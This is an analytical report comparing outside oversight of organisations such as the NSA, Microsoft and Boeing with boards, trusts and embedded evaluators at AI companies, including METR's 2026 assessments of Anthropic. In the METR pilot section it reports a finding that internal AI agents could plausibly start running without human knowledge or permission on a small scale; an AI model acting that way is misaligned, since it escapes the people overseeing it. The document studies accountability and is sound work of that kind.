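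The government reported the alert-list violations itself in January 2009. In its written response, the U.S. government (2009) admitted that the NSA's descriptions had been inaccurate, but asked the court to leave its order unchanged. On 2 March, 46 days after the first notice, the court instead barred the NSA from searching the records without case-by-case permission, except when there was an imminent threat to someone's life.

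Yet the court let the collection itself continue, mainly because the government repeatedly said it was vital to national security. The judges could not easily check that claim either. The government cited 275 reports that the NSA had sent to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and three new preliminary investigations. The court replied that opening an investigation did not prove much, and asked for a better justification. A dominant AI developer could make the same kind of claim about a secret model. An overseer that depended on the developer for evidence of both the dangers and the benefits would find it hard to refuse.

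The court also had to rely on the NSA to find the remaining problems. An internal review found a second tool that had searched the records improperly since 2006, and the NSA reported more violations in April. The court restored regular access in September. That same month, the NSA told the court about several more instances of mishandled data, according to Homan and Kincaid (2014).

The public learned about the programme in 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. Two years later, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. The act also provides for outside experts to argue before the court in important cases. Such an expert might have challenged the court's reading of the law in 2006, but would have read the same false description of the alert list as the judges. Leaving the records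 with the telephone companies probably constrains the NSA more, because it can no longer search them all without anyone else knowing. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to run its largest models on another organisation's computers.

### The technical committee at Microsoft

In 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft. An appeals court agreed in 2001 that the company had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems by shutting out programs, such as rival web browsers, that might have made Windows less important. The final judgment came in November 2002, more than four years after the lawsuit began.

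The Microsoft antitrust judgment created a technical committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could investigate, while the court could enforce the judgment. The Department of Justice called the arrangement unique and the committee's work invaluable in *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011).

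The longest job concerned the protocols, or rules of communication, that Windows computers use to exchange data with servers. Microsoft had to document them well enough for other companies to build products that worked with Windows, and to fix the errors and gaps the committee found. According to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011), more than 400 Microsoft employees and temporary staff worked on the documents. By 2011, 49 companies had licensed patents for the protocols, and 24 were selling products that used them.

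The report also allows a rough comparison of who finds faults. Of the 2,899 problems listed as unresolved at the end of February 2011, the committee had found 2,639, Microsoft 233, and the companies that licensed the protocols 27.

The licensees had a commercial reason to want good documents, yet their complaints made up less than 1% of the list. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the committee's police patrol found far more problems than the licensees' fire alarms. The figures overstate the committee's share, because it had just submitted a huge batch of problems before a deadline and the list leaves out everything Microsoft had already fixed. Even so, this is the best evidence in the four cases that skilled outsiders with good access can find problems that neither the company nor its customers would report.

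The work took much longer than planned. The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but the documents were not ready. According to the Department of Justice, the two sides agreed in 2006 to extend the relevant parts of the judgment, and the committee's term, to November 2009. They later asked for another 18 months. The committee kept finding faults even near the end. It had agreed to stop submitting new ones on 1 January 2011, and on 31 December 2010 there were 6,018 open problems, about five times as many as in April and more than anyone had expected. Microsoft and the committee resolved nearly all of them within four months, and the judgment expired in May 2011.

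In the last few weeks, the committee, which only had the power to inspect, took over one group of documents and rewrote them because this was quicker. Microsoft promised to publish them without changing the substance. Rewriting technical manuals did no harm, but it would be more worrying if an overseer of an AI developer began rewriting the developer's training code, because nobody would then be checking the overseer's work.

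The Department of Justice considers the judgment a success. It says Microsoft stopped the behaviour that led to the lawsuit, nearly every market for the affected programs became more competitive, and the judgment helped cloud computing and mobile devices develop as possible threats to Windows. The department was assessing its own case, though, and the internet and smartphones might have weakened Microsoft anyway.

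Of the four examples, Microsoft best supports the view that outsiders can replace internal checks. Its leaders kept command of the company, and nobody inside gained a veto over them. That includes the compliance officers required by the judgment, who briefed directors and executives on its terms each year. Outsiders with access, expertise and the backing of a court were enough to make the company do a large amount of work it would not otherwise have done.

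However, the task was unusually well suited to outsiders. The committee knew exactly which documents to examine and could test whether they were correct. Delay harmed competitors but could not cause a disaster. The court had already found that Microsoft had broken the law. An overseer trying to determine whether an AI model is safe to use for research has none of these advantages and cannot take nine years to finish.

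### The four cases compared

| Condition | FAA and Boeing | NRC and Davis-Besse | Surveillance court and NSA | Technical committee and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Poor: Boeing's staff did not pass on key test results | Good access, but some false company records | Very poor: only the NSA's own reports, which were wrong | Good: source code and documents |
| Speed | 135 days from first crash to grounding | At least four years to discover the corrosion | Over two and a half years to learn of the violations, then 46 days to act | Over four years to reach a judgment, then more than eight to carry it out |
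| Competence | Had experts, but managers sometimes overruled them | Inspectors did not recognise the signs | Judges could not test the NSA's account | Strong: software specialists |
| Independence | Weak: Boeing employed the FAA's representatives | Fairly strong, though the inspector general suspected deference to the company | Strong, but the judges heard only one side | Fairly strong, though Microsoft paid and chose one member |
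| Power to impose consequences | Strong, but slow to use it | Weak fines, strong control over restarting | Strong, but let the collection continue | Strong, through the court |

Each of these overseers had the legal power to stop the organisation or penalise it heavily, so a lack of power does not explain their failures. The FAA could have grounded the plane in December 2018, and the NRC could have closed Davis-Besse in 2000 if it had understood the photographs. Larger fines would probably have made little difference. This suggests that giving an AI regulator the legal power to block a model would be the easier part of oversight, at least while the developer still obeys the law.

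The cases provide less evidence on whether internal checks would have done better. An independent engineer at Boeing with the power to hold up MCAS might have prevented both crashes, since someone had already asked the right question. At Davis-Besse, the restart schedule limited how much acid workers could remove, so a safety manager who could delay the restart might have exposed the corrosion two years earlier. But an internal veto would not have helped much at the NSA, because the lawyer who wanted the report to be accurate could not get a correct answer from his colleagues.

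Oversight failures also tend to leave better records than successes. Congress may spend 18 months investigating a design flaw that a regulator missed, while an inspector who notices rust early produces a repair order that few people read. The NRC oversaw 104 reactors at 65 sites, and by GAO's account it went 23 years without a problem as serious as Davis-Besse. Oversight may have prevented such problems, or the operators may have been careful for their own reasons.

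To tell the difference, one would need to compare the same organisation with and without its overseer, and no such comparison exists for Boeing and the FAA or for the NSA and its court. Investigators also have hindsight. The House committee could search 600,000 pages for the few emails about MCAS because two planes had crashed and it knew which system to look for. In 2016, the FAA would have had to pick out the same emails from everything else Boeing was doing, which is closer to the position an AI overseer would be in.

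## Boards and trusts set over technology companies

The state gave the overseers in those four cases their authority. A technology company can also set up its own overseer, such as a board or trust with powers that its managers do not control. If that works, the company can keep one boss who still answers to somebody, without waiting for a legislature to act.

### What makes a board external

In March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on the ethics of AI. Nine days later, after employees protested about one of the members, Google dissolved it. The council was not independent, because Google could abolish it whenever it became awkward.

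A board is external to the extent that the chief executive cannot choose its members, remove them or decide what they hear. It also needs some power to act against the chief executive. Many boards have only some of these features. Distinguished outsiders may know only what management tells them, and a well-informed board may have no power beyond written criticism. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* examines how such design choices affect a board's ability to reduce risks from AI. The directors of an ordinary company are only partly external. They can usually dismiss the chief executive, who has often helped to choose them and whose staff write their briefings.

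### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no vote on the nonprofit's board. The directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. On paper the board was very independent of investors but less independent of management, because three of its six members worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

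On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but the board refused and appointed its second interim chief executive in three days.

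On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate him. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

No court overruled OpenAI's board, and nobody seriously disputed its right to dismiss a chief executive, but it knew too little and had almost no allies. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

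Much of what the outside directors knew came from insiders. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent them a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. By Monday, both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The board had lost the support of the insiders it had relied on, and it never explained to the staff in detail why it had fired Altman.

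Some OpenAI staff backed Altman out of loyalty. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and his departure put the sale at risk. Engineers can restrain a leader by withholding their labour, but at OpenAI that power protected Altman from the board.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. Directors with clear evidence of danger might have kept the support of more staff.

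Competition also helped Altman, since employees could credibly threaten to leave only because Microsoft could hire them all. Employees of a dominant developer would have nowhere comparable to go. That would strengthen the board's position, at least until models did so much of the research that the leader hardly needed the staff.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could review the plan because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters and charitable assets in California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge after "engagement and prompting" from the two officials. The business became a public benefit corporation,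 a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed in October 2025 not to object, a little over a year after she began her review.

In return, OpenAI made commitments that address several of the weaknesses of 2023. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

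The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and must receive all the safety information its directors receive. This access should make the chair less likely to first learn of a major launch from social media.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI adds terms that neither side can end without the other's consent. It requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it changes the company's mission or weakens the nonprofit's power to appoint directors. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly. The nonprofit can call on the company's research, models and staff, and if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.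 A San Francisco court settles disputes over the agreement. These terms are much closer to a credible promise than a policy the company can rewrite.

The agreement still has gaps. Only two of the nonprofit's directors have to stay off the company's board, so the others can sit on both and supervise themselves. OpenAI has to notify California before it changes the committee's authority, but the agreement does not forbid the change. The attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review transactions that require notice, not to test models. The memorandum also records that he was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told him, roughly as the surveillance court relied on what the NSA told it.

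The wording is ambiguous about models that stay inside the company. The committee has explicit power to halt releases, and using a model for research is not a release. It also oversees safety in "model development and deployment", so its approval right might cover internal use, but nobody outside OpenAI can count on that.

The committee's decisions are not public, according to an article in Just Security, so outsiders also cannot easily tell whether it has ever refused anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic of the deal, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The closest counterexample is Altman's dismissal, which lasted five days.

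The attorneys general got as much as they did because OpenAI wanted approval for its restructuring, which they could refuse. Congress had the same kind of leverage over Henry Paulson in 2008. A dominant developer that had already finished its restructuring would have less reason to bargain.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has given a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, control over part of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so the chief executive does not appoint them.

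The Trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects, and their majority on the board has been fragile. According to the blog post *The Trust*, the Trust's appointees first outnumbered the other directors on 14 April 2026, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported on 7 October that his seat was still empty, which left three directors appointed by the Trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have done so on his own dismissal, but a tie would have kept him in his job.

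Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026 with a new division of control. Under the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The company's stated reason is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders.

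The Trust's powers are narrower than its majority of board seats suggests. Popular AI notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence decisions mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that one of the Trust's seats needs additional approval. If the board still has seven seats, the Trust can fill only three without that approval, one short of a majority.

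The bigger weakness is that shareholders can change the Trust. When Anthropic first described it, the company said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called these provisions a failsafe for an experimental design, and said the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power. The article *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, or shown that the Trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

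In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The Trust is therefore stronger than a purely advisory body, because the founders cannot overrule it alone. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the Trust is supposed to check, and at OpenAI, employees' support for Altman defeated the board. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees could vote as well as threaten to leave.

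Few people can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, so a stake that size would cost many billions of dollars.

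It is also unclear whether the trustees have the right expertise. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, who joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing directors, but it is less likely to be enough for deciding whether a research model is safe to use.

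### A commitment the company could drop

A developer can easily remove constraints it has set for itself. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the version of 24 February 2026, before the Trust had its majority. According to *The Trust*, the company would now stop only if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was material.

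The same post gives Anthropic's reasons. The company thought that ambiguities in the old policy were making the public case for safety less clear, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest precautions only made sense if the whole industry took them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, added another reason, that the strict commitment had put the company's teams under pressure to play down what their models could do.

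That last reason deserves to be taken seriously. Gujarat's auditors shaded their readings too, but the reform there kept the legal limit and changed the auditors' incentives. Anthropic relaxed the limit, though it has since let METR examine its work. (The next section covers evaluators of this kind.)

Whether or not the decision was wise, it did not require any outsider's consent. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the company's board only had to consult the Trust before approving changes. If the leaders of a dominant developer had made the same commitment, they could have withdrawn it in the same way as soon as it became a burden.

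Under the new policy, a dominant developer would always meet the first condition for stopping, because it is always in the lead, so only the size of the risk would be in question. But it would need less outside approval. According to Sharma, the chief executive and another company officer normally decide whether the risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the Trust must both approve only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals pose similar risks anyway. A company without rivals could not use that argument, so its leaders would have to justify the risk on its own terms, but they would also decide whether that justification was adequate.

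### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest-running outside body created by a technology company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set it up in 2020 to rule on difficult decisions about what people may post. The company or its users can bring cases, as the host of the podcast episode *Deviation from the Teen* explains. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust, which makes it awkward for the company to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling by cutting its budget. Meta has promised to obey rulings on individual posts and accounts. It must respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations but can reject them.

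The board's most famous case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely in January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. In May the board agreed that he had broken the rules, but held that Facebook was wrong to impose an "indeterminate and standardless penalty", as Tech Policy Press' *Taking Stock of Facebook vs. Trump* reports. It gave Facebook six months to reach a proper decision. Facebook complied a month later by setting the suspension at two years, though no law required it to do so.

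The board was much weaker when it wanted information. It asked Facebook 46 questions about the Trump case, and Facebook refused to answer seven, including some about whether the design of its news feed had made Trump's posts more visible. When Facebook referred the case, it also did not mention cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. In September 2021, the public learned how large this system was from documents leaked by an employee, Frances Haugen. The board then said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". The board had independent members, its own staff and money, and direct contact with the company, but it still needed a whistleblower to learn the extent of cross-check.

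Meta's Oversight Board also has a narrow reach. According to its annual report, in 2021 it received more than a million appeals and issued 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta. The small number of decisions matters less than it would for an ordinary court, because the board chooses cases that raise wider issues, but Meta decides how far to apply each ruling to other posts. The board cannot order Meta to change its algorithms or its business. A similar body at an AI company could rule on whether a chatbot should have answered a question, but might have no say over a model that no customer uses.

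Members of the Oversight Board have urged AI companies to learn from it. Nossel's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* criticises the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, published by Tech Policy Press, her colleagues summarise her complaint that the document has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. They also call Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but say it works in "near-total opacity". They have an interest in the success of boards like their own, but their complaint about secrecy was fair when they made it.

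### How well the defence of such boards holds up

Defenders of company-made boards argue that these boards know the business better than a regulator does, can act within days, and need no new law. Their record on knowledge is poor. OpenAI's directors and Meta's board both had a formal relationship with the company and still missed important facts. The rights OpenAI has now given the chair of its safety committee are an improvement, but they mostly guarantee that the chair hears what the directors hear. If the chief executive keeps something from the directors, the chair misses it too. Microsoft's technical committee, by contrast, could read the source code itself.

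Boards can act quickly. OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive in a day, far faster than any regulator described so far. The Oversight Board took almost four months to rule on Trump's suspension, but the delay did little damage because the suspension stayed in force while the board deliberated. An internal research model, by contrast, keeps working while the board deliberates, unless the leaders need permission first.

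Companies can create such boards without new legislation, which matters when legislatures are slow. But a board whose powers rest only on the company's goodwill has little recourse in a dispute. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press (AP) that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Experts also told the AP that Anthropic's filings leave the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. (A later section covers the board reviews that AI companies pledged under an accord with the White House.)

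The strongest protections in these cases came from laws that already existed. Charity law let two attorneys general bargain with OpenAI. Outsiders had wanted to read the governing agreement of Anthropic's Trust since 2023, and loops was still asking for it in early October 2026. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, when it applied to sell shares to the public and had to disclose how it was governed. A developer rich enough to stay private could have kept such an agreement secret.

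## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

OpenAI's directors and Meta's Oversight Board had formal authority but missed important facts. Outside evaluators, by contrast, may learn a great deal about an AI company but cannot order it to do anything. During 2026 several companies let evaluators see more than before, and the results are the best evidence so far on how much outsiders can learn about an unreleased model and how much of that they can tell anyone else.

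### What outsiders can test without permission

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but safeguards against misuse may make the results uninformative. In June 2026, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused some of their test prompts, and others were redirected to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this redirection happened every time, so a score would have measured the wrong model.

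Evaluators of the leading closed models need the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders cannot download a model that a company keeps for its own research.

A company can refuse outside testing even when a government asks for it. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together previously. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) repeats a *Financial Times* report that the decision caused concern inside the British government.

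### Four levels of assurance

When a company lets auditors in, outsiders need to know how much to trust the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor must accept without verifying.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and its conclusions mainly cover one system. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for every developer no more than about a year behind the state of the art. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At each higher level, auditors assume less about the company's systems and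 procedures, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company.

An AAL-1 auditor could test the research model from the earlier example if the company handed it over, but would have to trust that the company had nothing stronger. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the records of what the model was working on and interview the people who use it. Someone could still have left a second model out of the records, and only an AAL-4 audit could rule that out.

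Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early trials to change this. The difficulty at the highest level is probably that the auditor has to prove a negative. They would need to account for all the company's computing power and confirm that nobody had edited the logs, ideally without learning commercially valuable secrets. The public would most want an AAL-4 audit of a dominant developer, because no competitor is likely to expose a deception that the auditors missed.

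Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They would combine occasional deep assessments with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. Automatic monitoring would shorten the oversight lag the most, but it would require giving outsiders a permanent connection to the company's systems.

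Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But they also call for oversight of the auditors, modelled on the body that supervises the accounting firms that audit American public companies. The AI equivalent could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### A pilot with four companies

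The largest trial of this kind of access ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. (It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to stop.)

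Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. After that, METR wrote a public report on all four.

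METR assessed companies rather than particular products, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of waiting for a launch. This deals with the most basic problem in the research-model example, that outsiders may not know the model exists. The companies also had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to get company approval before publishing.

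METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Four companies appear in the public report, but readers cannot tell whether others joined and withdrew.

A company that quietly leaves an evaluation scheme distorts the published results, even if everything in them is true. Suppose twenty companies join and the evaluators find serious problems at six, or 30%. If three of those six leave quietly, the public sees problems at three companies out of seventeen, or 18%. If a dominant developer were the only company in the scheme and it left, the public would see no report and might never learn that an evaluation had taken place.

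Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and several interesting supporting details were removed without disclosure.

The pressure on METR was partly social. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful evaluator might do much of this anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

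The pilot considerably narrowed the information gap for METR, at least for a month. The public learned much less, getting a credible account of the industry as a whole but little help identifying which company was being careless.

METR's work since then suggests that the need for good relations has not made it timid. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

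Three months after METR's criticism, Anthropic gave METR's staff much deeper access. But a dominant developer might have fewer reasons to take criticism well than Anthropic, which had close rivals and a reputation for safety.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a person-year in total.

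Besides interviewing staff, METR saw figures on the main stages of training and the computing power that each one used. It also saw benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

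*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR learned the dates on which models became available to most of Anthropic's employees. These dates were simple information, but among the most useful things METR learned. An outsider who watches only product launches has no such dates for a model that never launches, and would miss the period in which it might be helping to build its successor.

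METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. That was reasonable, because a study of research speed depends more on records than on a few weeks with a model, but it meant that METR took the scores from Anthropic's data. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The check would have given outsiders good evidence of the company's priorities, which they still do not have.

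Most of the METR team agreed on the estimate that the pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
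| Benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons why the last figure is so much lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

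METR also guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run.

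METR's access appears to have taught it something that outsiders could not have worked out. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone were consistent with a single jump in capability and no lasting change in the pace of progress, but that the internal models made this explanation hard to believe. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Those forecasts may not measure exactly the same thing as METR's estimate, but they suggest that well-informed people outside the company greatly underestimated the acceleration, and that access corrected them.

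### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic had a contractual right to remove non-public information from METR's published report. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

Because Anthropic used the right on most of the key evidence, METR added a table of what it could and could not discuss. The material it saw but could not describe included important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. An overseer would need much the same information to judge how soon AI might take over the company's research.

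The table is useful because readers of the November assessment can see roughly where details are missing, whereas the February pilot could omit them without a notice. But knowing that a forecast exists does not help anyone check it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

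Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on X. In Brinsa's account, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but said, as the company had, that the details could help its rivals. This is a serious argument on safety grounds, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But it is a reason not to publish the details, and does not explain why a second group of outsiders could not check METR's reading in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

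### One risk report in two versions

Through its access, METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which allowed an unusual comparison.

The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa quotes it, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

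The public sentence matched the company's best guess, so it was not false. But Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a factor of two, so it matters how close the speed-up is to two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, but the confidence interval for METR's main benchmark estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to show which side of the threshold a company is on. The choice of words therefore determined what the public believed. Someone who read only the public version in August had little reason to think the company might already have crossed its threshold. METR, which had the private version and the other data, thought this was plausible, and the public learned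 that in November.

This is the clearest measurement anyone has of the information gap at an AI company, and it came from a company that was cooperating. Anthropic's staff gave an honest estimate but put the more worrying half in the confidential version, and only an outsider who had read both versions could point this out.

### Access like an employee's

On 15 October 2026, two weeks before METR finished that assessment, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in which METR's staff would become *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese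 journalist 春夏冬 in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It will therefore show the evidence to evaluators, who will publish reasoned conclusions. Its stated aim is to close the information gap for the evaluators, but this will not close the gap for anyone else.

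Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the evaluators can publish their conclusions even if Anthropic objects. The headline's claim that the company will not be able to silence them is true of their conclusions, but Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. The November assessment showed how much evidence redactions can remove while leaving the conclusion in place.

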